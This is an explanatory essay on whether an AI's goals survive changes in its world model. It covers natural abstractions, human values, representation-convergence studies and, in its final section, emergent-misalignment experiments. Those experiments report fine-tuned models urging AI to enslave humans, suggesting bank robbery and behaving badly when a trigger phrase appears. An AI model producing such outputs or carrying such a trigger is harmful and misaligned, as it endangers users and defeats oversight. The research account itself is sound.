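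The choice of which parts of a system to track separately can change what an observer finds. In a working fluorescent lamp, the free electrons are at roughly 10,000 K while the tube stays cool enough to touch. An observer who tracks the electrons separately finds two temperatures, while one who treats everything inside the tube as one gas finds no single temperature that describes it well.

The critic also objects that temperature has no single microscopic basis, because it is something different in molecules and in radiation. For someone with a goal, this looks more like an advantage. In an oven containing only radiation, a cook could still aim for a certain temperature, but not for a certain molecular speed.

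The critic's example of general relativity bears more directly on goals. The theory is supposed to reduce to Newton's when gravity is weak and speeds are low. According to the critic, making this precise required a new geometric version of Newton's theory, and whether the reduction works depends on which quantities one wants to preserve. An agent with a goal can at least partly say which quantities to preserve, since it needs the ones its goal refers to. Agents with different goals might then judge the same change of theory differently.

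The critic sees physics as a patchwork of theories for different scales. In this view, today's AI systems are converging on a picture of the world at human scale, as human instruments record it. The critic accepts that this convergence may be strong and useful, but worries about agents that later act at other scales, where there is little evidence that concepts converge.

Not everyone thinks dependence on an observer is so damaging. *Yes, it's subjective, but why all the crabs?* responds to the view that temperature is subjective because it summarises microscopic details we don't know. It argues that by that standard an orange on the table is subjective too, since nobody knows its exact atomic makeup.

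### Minds with different senses and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues against convergence without using physics. It claims that when two minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because they are alike. For example, if two systems are identical except that one sees through a black-and-white camera, that one won't form a concept of blue.

One of the essay's thought experiments is a game on a board of 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white. A system moves a cursor around the board and can flip the pixel under it. System A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, it could store 72 rules, one for each combination of pixel and colour. If its trainers penalise long programs, it will do better to divide the board into "top half" and "bottom half", which requires only four rules. System B has the same limits but gets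 its points for a white outer rim and a black 4 × 4 square in the middle. It will presumably learn "rim" and "middle" instead of "top half" and "bottom half".

The essay concludes that convergence requires similar senses, environments, limits and goals, which makes the hypothesis nearly trivial. If goals do shape concepts this strongly, that might even help goals last in one respect. System B has a reason to keep the concept of a rim as long as it wants white rims, whatever else it learns about the board. But System B would have to maintain the concept itself, because a better model might not otherwise contain it.

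Wentworth replied that the environment does have to be mostly the same, but that the other three conditions are unnecessary for sufficiently capable minds. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts for them as their abilities grew. Wentworth said that a lack of convergence across different goals and limits would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. This assumes that the goals and environment reward fairly general abilities, which a tiny board game hardly does, and that the minds actually acquire them.

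Wentworth expects narrower minds to use only some of the natural abstractions, and similar minds to use similar subsets. Finding agents that used a continuum of concepts would therefore also count against the hypothesis.

These replies make the hypothesis testable, except that whenever two minds fail to share a concept, a defender can say that one of them was not general enough. To rule out that defense, researchers would need to measure general ability without looking at the minds' concepts.

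Others in the discussion suggested ways to limit the problem. One commenter suggested putting both systems on the same board, where A has to predict what B will do and so has a reason to learn about rims. Alex Altair, whose conversation with the author had prompted the essay, proposed that small changes to an agent's goal should change its concepts only slightly, and that only an enormously different goal should change them a lot. The author liked the idea but knew of no work on it.

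Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, put a similar objection to Wentworth about the standard example of a gas. Pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns, but an agent might care only about the position of one particle, which it can't learn from the pressure.

Wentworth answered that such an agent cannot choose what it can track, because collisions soon make its measurements of the particle useless, as they do for balls in a closed box. By a rough calculation, each collision in air multiplies an error in a molecule's position by about 200. An error a millionth as wide as an atomic nucleus therefore grows to the size of a molecule in about five collisions, which take less than a nanosecond. The agent's goal still makes sense, but the agent can hardly ever act on it.

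Soto and Wentworth then agreed that natural abstractions depend on the observer, because an agent with different sensors could track different things. Soto asked why this did not worry Wentworth, since an AI might develop a goal about "molecular squiggles" during training, and its concepts might then change to suit that goal until people could no longer understand them.

Wentworth answered with an argument about general intelligence. When players won't learn how to win a game until late, it helps to start by gathering resources and information and building tools that will be useful whatever the winning condition turns out to be. Goals and environments like these reward an agent for learning many concepts and picking up new ones quickly. Wentworth thinks people have this ability and dangerous AIs will too, so a person who attended to molecular squiggles could probably understand them. Soto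 found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments.

A commenter thought the answer covered only the concepts that agents need as means to their goals. An agent with a strange final goal would also need strange concepts to state it, besides the ones it shares with other agents. People could find those concepts hard to understand because they would first have to learn all the concepts underlying them. For example, the commenter doubted that anyone but a religious Jew would come up with the concept of a kosher animal unprompted. If this is right, two minds could share nearly all the concepts they use to predict the world but not the concept that one of them cares about most.

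### Ngo's question about values

Wanting to be happy is quite different from wanting the rim to be white or a particle to be on the left. Ngo asked in 2022 which human values are stable under ontology shifts, and suspected that few would fit well into a much more sophisticated ontology. The general argument is that human values grew out of rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which evolved as stand-ins for reproductive success. Rules of thumb tend to use messy concepts that don't hold up under closer examination.

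Besides betting and faith in God, Ngo's examples included personal identity, the satisfaction of preferences, and happiness. Personal identity is hard to apply to someone who can make copies of themselves. A person who wants as many preferences satisfied as possible could create vast numbers of beings whose preferences are very easy to satisfy, which is probably not what they had in mind. Happiness might turn out to be closely tied to things going better than expected, in which case deliberately seeking it would conflict with having accurate expectations.

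One commenter doubted the claim about happiness because their favourite singers reliably made them happy without surprising them. Another said that, unlike the Tooth Fairy, happiness is a working part of useful models of people. If a future decision-maker switched to a model that left happiness out, this commenter would consider that a failure to respect their wishes about how others should model them. This reply treats the choice of ontology as something people can have preferences about, and it works only if whoever builds the new model cares about those preferences.

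A few months earlier, in *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Ngo had asked whether different people's values move closer together or further apart as their ontologies improve, rather than whether a value survives.

Its example of moving closer relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Parfit's best-known case, surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up remember the original person's life, but they can't both be that person, because they are two different people. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, which comes in degrees, and not identity, which doesn't. Now take an egoist, who cares only about their own pleasure, and a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. One can write the goals of both as

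$$U = \sum_i c_i\, h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the pleasure of person $i$. The utilitarian sets every $c_i$ to 1. The egoist used to set it to 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, but after reading Parfit should give some weight to anyone who is partly continuous with them. That brings the two closer together.

The egoist's goals may not move very far, because without brain-splitting hardly anyone else is continuous with the egoist to any large degree. The main effect might be on how the egoist treats their own old age. A person of 80 is only partly continuous with the same person at 20, so a young egoist who accepts Parfit's argument has a reason to save less for retirement.

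In Ngo's example of values moving apart, two people both refuse to coerce others. Both come to think of themselves as made up of parts with different aims, such as career, relationships and morality. One decides that using guilt to make the other parts serve morality is also coercion, and stops doing it. The other decides that coercion only ever meant coercing other people. They began with the same value and now disagree, though neither seems to have made a mistake.

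This depends on what counts as a reasonable way to restate a value. An agent could pretend that its old ontology was true and carry on as before. Ngo thinks most people would call it irrational to keep valuing people's souls while saying that souls are not a meaningful concept. But concepts like "belief" and "value" also belong to an ontology, and may change as psychology improves. Ngo hopes that standards of rationality will converge more than moral values do, but guesses that those standards will never be complete.

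Philosophers are still restating the value of personal identity. More than thirty years after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, developed new arguments in Parfit's style that identity is unimportant in morality, and judged a similar challenge by Mark Johnston less successful.

### Quantum mechanics and the loss of God

Physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after their first course in quantum mechanics. A commenter offered this as evidence that people keep their goals across ontology shifts without any trouble. Another pointed out how large the shift is. In the many-worlds reading, physics describes an enormous branching tree of histories instead of a single one, and even the tree is not part of the basic ontology.

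One explanation is that quantum mechanics leaves everyday predictions about paintings and people almost unchanged. So although it is strange as physics, it is a refinement for a student's ordinary goals.

A less reassuring explanation is that the students never rebind their goals. A writer on ontological crises in people imagines a robot that collects loose change. Its goals refer to coins and furniture, and when a prankster replaces its world model with particle physics, it crashes because the new model contains no coins. The writer thinks people avoid this fate by keeping their old ontology and goals and learning rules for when to use a physics formula. The same arrangement might suit an artificial agent. But if this is what people do, the students' case shows only that a mind can keep two models side by side, not that a goal would survive if one model replaced the other.

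Losing a religion often affects people much more. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* treats it as the clear human example, because goals that came from the old view of life can seem obsolete or even meaningless, and the person has to rebuild their preferences. The writer with the robot disagreed, arguing that removing the gods from an ontology of gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter is a tiny change compared with switching to an ontology of particles.

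Both descriptions seem accurate, because a large change in ontology can have little effect on goals, and a small one can have a large effect. Learning quantum mechanics replaces nearly all of the most basic parts of a student's world model but hardly affects the variables the student cares about. Losing faith may remove only one being from the model, but that being may have been the reason for everything else the person valued. One commenter noted that someone who derives all of ethics from the rule "do what God wants" has no rules left without God. That person could instead do what God *would* want if God existed, which is no stranger than taking a fictional character as a role model. The commenter doubted that anyone's ethics really depends on a single rule. Most believers also care about their families and would continue to do so.

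People disagree about whether someone who loses their faith still has the same values. Ruthenis argued that only their beliefs and plans change. One objection was that a devout person would not accept their future unbelieving self as a legitimate heir. On this view, one agent has died and another has taken over its body and name. Ruthenis replied that religions encourage such beliefs to keep their members, and that a person's deepest values guide the rebuilding that follows. An outside observer would have trouble telling which view is right, since both predict a period of upheaval followed by a person with partly familiar habits.

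One commenter's experience fits either account. After giving up the idea that the universe has a meaning, they were depressed for about two weeks. Then they decided they cared about things simply because they were built that way, and found life better than before.

### Hindsight and human minds

Collections of cases like these depend heavily on who collects them. Temperature looks like a stable concept partly because we still use it and can trace its history back through everything people once called heat. Laudan's list has the opposite bias, since he was looking for failures. A fairer method would be to take an old list of concepts and find out what happened to each one.

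Antoine Lavoisier's *Elements of Chemistry* (1789) lists 33 simple substances. Chemists still count 23 of them as elements, including oxygen, iron and gold. Three more had not yet been isolated and correspond roughly to chlorine, fluorine and boron. Five, such as lime and magnesia, turned out to be compounds. The last two, light and caloric, are not chemical substances. So about four fifths of the entries still refer to an element. Someone who wanted a barrel of lime could have kept that goal too, because "lime" still refers to the same substance now that chemists know it is a compound. This is a better record than Laudan's list might suggest, but chemical substances are an easy case, and historians remember Lavoisier's table because so much of it was right.

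No comparable list of human values exists. Much of what looks like human goals surviving an ontology shift may also be new people acquiring similar goals under a new ontology, rather than one agent keeping its goal. Ruthenis pointed out that people did not stop valuing one another when they learned that they consist of atoms. A commenter replied that medieval people died without learning this, and that later generations, who had grown up with another picture of the world, inherited the word "human".

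The new generations also had human bodies and learned from human teachers. A child who hears about atoms already knows what people and tables are, and the teacher uses them to explain atoms. Few people have had to start with a model of atoms and work out which of them make up a table.

Human goals may also be partly independent of a person's world model. In *Science-informed normativity*, Ngo suggests that evolved instincts and emotions strongly determine people's values and use a more primitive ontology than the rest of the brain. For example, a physicist who believes that warmth is only molecular motion will still want to turn up the heating in a cold room.

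## Measurements of whether trained networks share concepts

The people in these cases had similar bodies and often similar teachers. Artificial neural networks can differ much more, because researchers can give two networks different designs and train one on photographs and the other on text. They can also examine the internal workings of both.

A network's *representation* of an input is a *vector*, a list of numbers that its later layers use to compute an answer. Two networks' vectors for the same picture usually look very different, because training doesn't fix the order of the numbers, and the vectors may also differ in length. Researchers therefore need comparisons that ignore these differences.

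### Comparing two networks

One approach is to check which inputs lie close together in each network. Suppose networks A and B each represent four words by a single number. (Real networks use hundreds or thousands.)

| | oak | pine | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Network B | 10 | 14 | 40 | 36 |

The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common. For $n$ inputs, it is

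$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in network A. With $k=1$ the score is 1, because in both networks oak and pine are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are cat and dog. With $k=2$, oak's neighbours are pine and cat in A but pine and dog in B, so oak scores one half. Pine also scores one half, while cat and dog score 1, and the average is 0.75. This is barely better than chance, since unrelated networks would score $k/(n-1) = 2/3$ on average.

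The score ignores distances. Cat and dog are twice as far apart as oak and pine in A, but equally far apart in B.

Another approach is to translate one network's vectors into the other's. In *model stitching*, researchers join the first half of one network to the second half of another with a simple trained connection. If the hybrid works well, the connection must have translated the vectors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that did this with networks trained on different collections of photographs. In another study, the first half of a network trained on English worked with the second half of one trained on French, without a trained connection.

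Researchers can also match individual features. Some single units in different vision networks, called "Rosetta Neurons", respond to the same visual patterns. But a concept can also be a direction that involves many units. For example, the step from "queen" to "king" may be roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". Such a direction can vary even within one network. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) trained a network on pictures of coloured shapes and found that the direction for shape never became fully parallel across colours. In their simplified model, the final result depends on both the inputs and the answers the network has to give. This is some evidence that a system's task shapes its concepts.

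### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues hypothesize that networks with different designs, data and training tasks are converging on the same statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato, who compared what people perceive to shadows on a cave wall.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision networks and found that the ones that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. It then compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision network received the pictures and the language model received the captions. The score was the average fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours that the two networks had in common. Better language models matched vision networks more closely, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours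 out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. The paper leaves open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The argument applies only to systems that do many tasks well, which resembles Wentworth's reply about general intelligence.

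They also have a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some networks learn by predicting which observations occur together. At their best, these networks give two observations $a$ and $b$ a similarity that equals, up to a constant,

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose oaks and acorns each appear in 1% of scenes, and appear together in 0.5%. They occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, so $K = \ln 50 \approx 3.9$. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same picture or the same sentence, then these frequencies are the same for pictures and sentences, and a vision network and a language model would arrive at the same similarities. The paper gives colour as a real example. The frequencies with which colours occur together in photographs produce an arrangement much like the one people perceive, and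 so do the frequencies in text.

Real captions leave out information, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to them. Someone who only touches an object can learn its shape but not its colour.

### Neighbours, distances and the size of the test

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the networks are supposed to be converging to. In 2026, several teams reanalysed the comparison of vision and language networks and reached different conclusions.

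Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike for statistical reasons. Their longer vectors produce more accidental correlations. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which is more likely to be high by chance when the networks are deeper and there are more pairs. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

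Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each picture has the wrong one, and repeat the whole comparison many times. If the real score is $s$, and only 5% of shuffled comparisons score above $\tau$, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.4$, for example, it is only about 0.17.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision networks and language models. One of their measures, *centred kernel alignment*, compares all the similarities between inputs in one network with all those in the other. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement of inputs, and called this the Aristotelian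 Representation Hypothesis.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison mixes the question of whether networks agree locally or globally with the question of whether they agree on relations or on distances. To measure global relations, the paper linked all the inputs into a single tree with the smallest possible total length. Larger networks agreed more on these links. When the score also required similar distances, agreement fell both locally and globally. At a moderately strict setting, where a 10% difference in distance reduces a shared link's value to 0.39, 39% of the local score and 35% of the global score remained.

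The tree may add less than it appears to. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Such links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared in the pairs they studied. They also found that the correction for shuffled captions can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and centred kernel alignment from 0.68 to −0.85, largely because of how it handles the best match over many layers. The trend survived with fixed layers and the original preparation of the data. Whether networks converge globally therefore remains open.

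The score also depends on the size of the test set. With only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have the same neighbours in both networks because the set contains few other cars. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set to 15 million, and the score for one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a set that large, the photograph's nearest neighbour might be a car at the same angle in the vision network and a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

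Some of this fall is expected, because matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than matching ten out of 1,024. When the team kept $k$ at 1% of the inputs, the score stayed stable as the set grew. But pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large sets. Networks of the same kind therefore agree on fine details that pictures and text don't share. Longer captions, of up to 500 words, raised the score but didn't close the gap, and most of the improvement came within the first 100 to 250 words. More recent language models also fell short of the trend that Huh and colleagues found, at least when the team measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

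A low neighbour score need not be a problem for an agent's goals, because two networks can represent the same features but weight them differently. Suppose two networks represent animals by species (dog 0, cat 1) and pose (standing 0, lying 1), but one multiplies pose by ten and the other multiplies species by ten. A standing dog's nearest neighbour is a standing cat in the first network and a lying dog in the second. The score with $k=1$ is zero for these four animals, yet rescaling the features converts each network's vectors into the other's. The translatability theorem only concerns whether a concept can be recovered at all, and translation tests that more directly than neighbour scores do.

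### Translation without paired examples

An *embedding model* is a network that turns a passage of text into one vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate one embedding model's vectors into another's. Their translator, vec2vec, learned from a million vectors from each of two models. The task was unusually hard because the vectors came from different passages, so vec2vec never saw two vectors for the same text.

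The translator was trained to produce vectors that a second network could not distinguish from real ones. Translating a vector there and back also had to return roughly the original, and passages whose vectors were similar before translation had to have similar vectors afterwards. The translator could meet these requirements only if the two collections of vectors had much the same shape.

The researchers tested the translator by having it convert vectors for new passages and checking whether each result was closest to the correct vector among 8,192 candidates. For pairs of models built on different underlying networks, the closest candidate was the correct one 82–100% of the time. For three models built on the same earlier network, BERT, it was correct at least 99% of the time even without conversion. Those models agree because they share that starting network, so only the other pairs are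 good evidence of convergence.

The training text came from questions and Wikipedia articles. On medical records, the success rate for models with different underlying networks fell to between 1% and 60%, which is still far above chance but a poor basis for transferring a goal to unfamiliar domains. For one pair of models, the success rate fell from 95% on ordinary text to 8% on medical records, even though the average similarity between a translated vector and the correct one only fell from 0.87 to 0.85. Medical records presumably resemble one another so closely that a small error in the translated vector is enough to match it to the wrong record.

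Average similarity can therefore hide failures on fine distinctions and miss rare cases completely. If a concept's disputed cases make up one input in 100,000, a test set of 1,024 inputs has about a 1% chance of containing any. If it did contain one, getting that input's own neighbours wrong would change the nearest-neighbour score by at most 0.001.

### Equal and nearly equal predictions

*Identifiability theory* asks how far a model's predictions determine its internal representation. Many networks, including most language models, choose among possible outputs by

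$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(f(x) \cdot g(y)\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector for the input and $g(y)$ is the vector for a possible output, such as the next word.

Suppose two such networks use vectors of length $M$ and give every output exactly the same probability. For any output $y$ and a fixed reference output $y_0$, the log of the odds between them is $f(x)\cdot(g(y)-g(y_0))$, so this quantity must be the same in both networks. Taking $M$ sufficiently varied outputs gives $M$ linear equations, and solving them gives

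$$f(x) = A\,f'(x)$$

for a fixed matrix $A$. The networks' final representations are thus the same up to a linear transformation, a mixture of stretching, rotating and shearing.

No two separately trained networks make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee linearly similar representations. They constructed pairs of networks whose predictions became almost identical while their representations stayed almost as far from a linear match as possible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a measure of linear similarity that runs from 0 to 1 never exceeded 0.001.

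Two networks can make nearly identical predictions and still have different representations, because they can differ on improbable outputs. Suppose both give "truck" a probability close to 1 for the same picture, but one gives "ship" a probability of $10^{-6}$ and "horse" $10^{-9}$, and the other gives them the reverse. The divergence between their predictions is only about $10^{-5}$ bits, although their odds of ship to horse differ by a factor of a million. These odds help determine where the truck lies in each representation.

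Something similar happened when Nielsen and colleagues trained the same network design twice on small photographs in ten categories. In one network, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other, between cars and horses. The two networks performed about equally well, but their predictions diverged by about 1.1. The experiment therefore shows that equally good networks can differ, which is weaker than the theorem. The networks also had to represent each picture as a vector of just two numbers, and larger networks have more room. In a separate experiment with artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

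The theorem is consistent with the translation theorems, because the representations it constructs are related by a non-linear function, so a more complicated translator could still convert one into the other. But many practical tools detect only concepts that are represented linearly. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that in *distillation*, where a student network learns to copy a teacher's predictions, the student can match those predictions well and still lose human concepts that a simple linear test could read from the teacher. Training the student to match the teacher's log-odds as well as its probable answers preserved more of these concepts. If an engineer defined a goal using a linear test on the teacher, the same test might not work on the student.

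### Brains and language models

Trained networks can be compared with human brains, which nobody designed. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans of 49 English speakers, 35 Chinese speakers and 29 French speakers as they listened to a recording of *The Little Prince*, about 100 minutes long, in their own language.

The team first compared three language models of the same design, each trained on only one of the languages. They used half of the roughly 1,650 sentences to find a rotation that lined up one model's vectors with another's, and tested it on the rest. After allowing for the scores of untrained models, the average correlation was 0.115, rising from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers. The models clearly have something in common, but most of their structure did not line up under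 a rotation.

The team trained a model for each listener to predict that person's brain activity from the language model's vectors for the story. A model trained on an English listener also predicted the activity of French and Chinese listeners hearing the same passages in their own languages. The predictions were only slightly weaker across languages than within one, and they succeeded in nearly the same brain regions.

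This is good evidence that the language models contain information that listeners' brains also use, whichever language the listeners hear. It is weaker evidence of shared individual concepts. All the listeners followed the same events in the same order, so some of the agreement could come from broad features of a scene, such as whether it is frightening.

### Shared data and shared meaning

The language models in these studies learned from text people wrote, and the vision networks from photographs people chose to take. Koepke and colleagues consider broad agreement between pictures and text unsurprising, because the training data overlap on the internet. Huh and colleagues say that researchers often aim for systems that reason like people and many use similar hardware, which could make networks alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

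A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that minds in the same world are supposed to have similar data. That reply is fair for photographs of trees, but text already reflects human concepts. A network that predicts English has to learn "tree" because people use the word, whether or not an alien would have any use for the concept. Agreement between two such networks is good evidence that machines can learn human concepts, but much weaker evidence that any mind would find them.

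Similar structure also doesn't settle what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the *disjunction problem*, which philosophers often illustrate with horses and cows. If a mental state occurs when someone sees a horse, and also when they see a cow on a dark night, it could mean "horse", with occasional mistakes, or "horse or dimly lit cow". Two networks could share this state exactly, and their similarity score would be the same on either reading. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in its tasks. On the second reading, an agent with the goal of getting more horses might be able to satisfy it with dimly lit cows.

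The score also doesn't show what goals either network has, since agents with opposite goals can share a concept, as the kind person and the sadist do. Testing whether models come to prefer the same things requires separate experiments.

### Concepts from chess and physics

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues found that the program had developed many concepts that human players use, such as the balance of material and threats to the king. This is some of the better evidence for convergence because shared human data can't explain the overlap, although AlphaZero and human players did have the same rules and aim.

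AlphaZero also seems to have concepts that people lacked. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for directions in its internal vectors that explained why it chose one plan over another. They kept those that another network could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, together with AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions of the same kind. With only four players, the study can't rule out that they improved through ordinary practice. The result suggests that experts can learn at least some machine concepts, though the method selected teachable ones.

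Physics is another test, because one set of observations can support several formulations of the same theory. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many copies of a network on standard mechanics problems, each from a different random starting point. On simple problems, the networks tended towards a Hamiltonian theory, which describes motion by position and momentum. As the problems became more complex, they moved towards a Lagrangian theory, which uses position and velocity. The random starting point strongly affected what each network learned.

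For a ball of known mass $m$, these theories make the same predictions. The translation between them is $v = p/m$, where $v$ is velocity and $p$ is momentum. An agent that wants the ball to roll at two metres per second could keep its goal in either theory, even if velocity is not a basic variable in its new model.

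## Experiments on how trained goals attach to concepts

Any set of training examples fits more than one goal. A language model trained to give bad medical advice could learn only that, or it could learn to be harmful in general, and it would behave the same way during training in either case. Researchers can tell which it learned by asking it about other subjects. Most such experiments use *fine-tuning*, a short period of further training on a small set of examples. The model has already learned its concepts from a huge amount of text by then, so the experiments test which of those concepts a new behavior attaches to.

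### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to say that AI should enslave humans and to give people dangerous advice. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were harmful, while the original model gave no harmful answers. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports that, in a survey, experts failed to predict the result.

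Secure answers to similar requests did not have this effect, and insecure answers did not have it either when users said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The code in that control was just as insecure, but writing it no longer betrayed the user. The model therefore seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. The model became broadly harmful after training on any of the sets of incorrect answers, but not after training on correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

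Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers made it broadly harmful too. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the model could hardly have learned a whole harmful character from scores alone. They suggest that training drew on something the model already had.

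If natural concepts are roughly discrete, as Wentworth proposed, a slightly inaccurate pointer should still pick out the right one. In these experiments, that discreteness may have worked against whoever chose the training examples. The examples showed bad code or bad advice, but the models learned a broader, nearby concept.

### Why training favours the broad solution

A model can be trained to give bad medical advice and remain otherwise harmless, but adding good advice on other subjects to the training data didn't work well. When Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the model became broadly harmful even when only a sixth of the examples were bad. When the bad examples were rare enough to prevent this, the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

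They succeeded by adding a penalty for changes outside medicine. Training then minimised

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \beta\, D_{\text{other}}$$

where $L_{\text{medical}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the harmful medical answers, $D_{\text{other}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on other subjects, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

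| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Harmful answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| One part bad medical advice to twelve parts good advice | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

They then compared the broad and narrow solutions. The broad one was more *efficient*: it predicted the training answers better, and usually needed a smaller change to the model's parameters to do so. It was also more *stable*. They tested this by mixing noise into the learned change $x$,

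$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon\, y$$

where $y$ is perpendicular to $x$ and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of noise. At every level of noise, the narrow solution got worse faster. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly harmful.

With a weaker penalty, the model gave no harmful answers to general questions, but it began giving them when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made. The model had learned the broad solution and the penalty had only suppressed it, so testing behavior alone would not have revealed it.

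It is odd that a generally harmful model should be better at predicting bad *medical* advice. In the discussion, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model has to decide whether each question is medical, and pays heavily when it gets this wrong. Suppose the broad model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 every time. Its average loss, measured by the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.11. The narrow model gives it 0.95 on 98% of questions, but on the other 2% it doesn't recognise the question as medical and gives it only 0.001. Its average loss is

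$$0.98 \times 0.051 + 0.02 \times 6.9 \approx 0.19$$

A commenter objected that models recognise medical questions very well and could assume that doubtful ones are medical. Another replied that slight doubt is enough, since a question about a painful jaw might be medical or dental. This explanation was still a hypothesis, but it fits another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, in which the code was insecure when the request contained a trigger phrase and secure otherwise. That model was harmful mainly when the trigger was present. Its training data included requests with and without the trigger, so ignoring the trigger would have increased its loss.

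### Villains in the training text

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o to find out why bad code, bad medical advice and a wish to enslave humanity should belong to the same concept. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal vectors down into many directions, or *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation had increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They added each one to the original model's vectors to see whether it caused harmful answers.

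The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model harmful, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less harmful. Several other strong features were related to sarcasm. Some reasoning models mentioned a new persona in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy".

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text because they help it predict what comes next. A villain or a joker is more likely to give bad advice than a helpful assistant is. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those characters, and the model also adopts the rest of their behavior.

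Later work supports parts of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced harmful answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it less likely that the fine-tuning created them.

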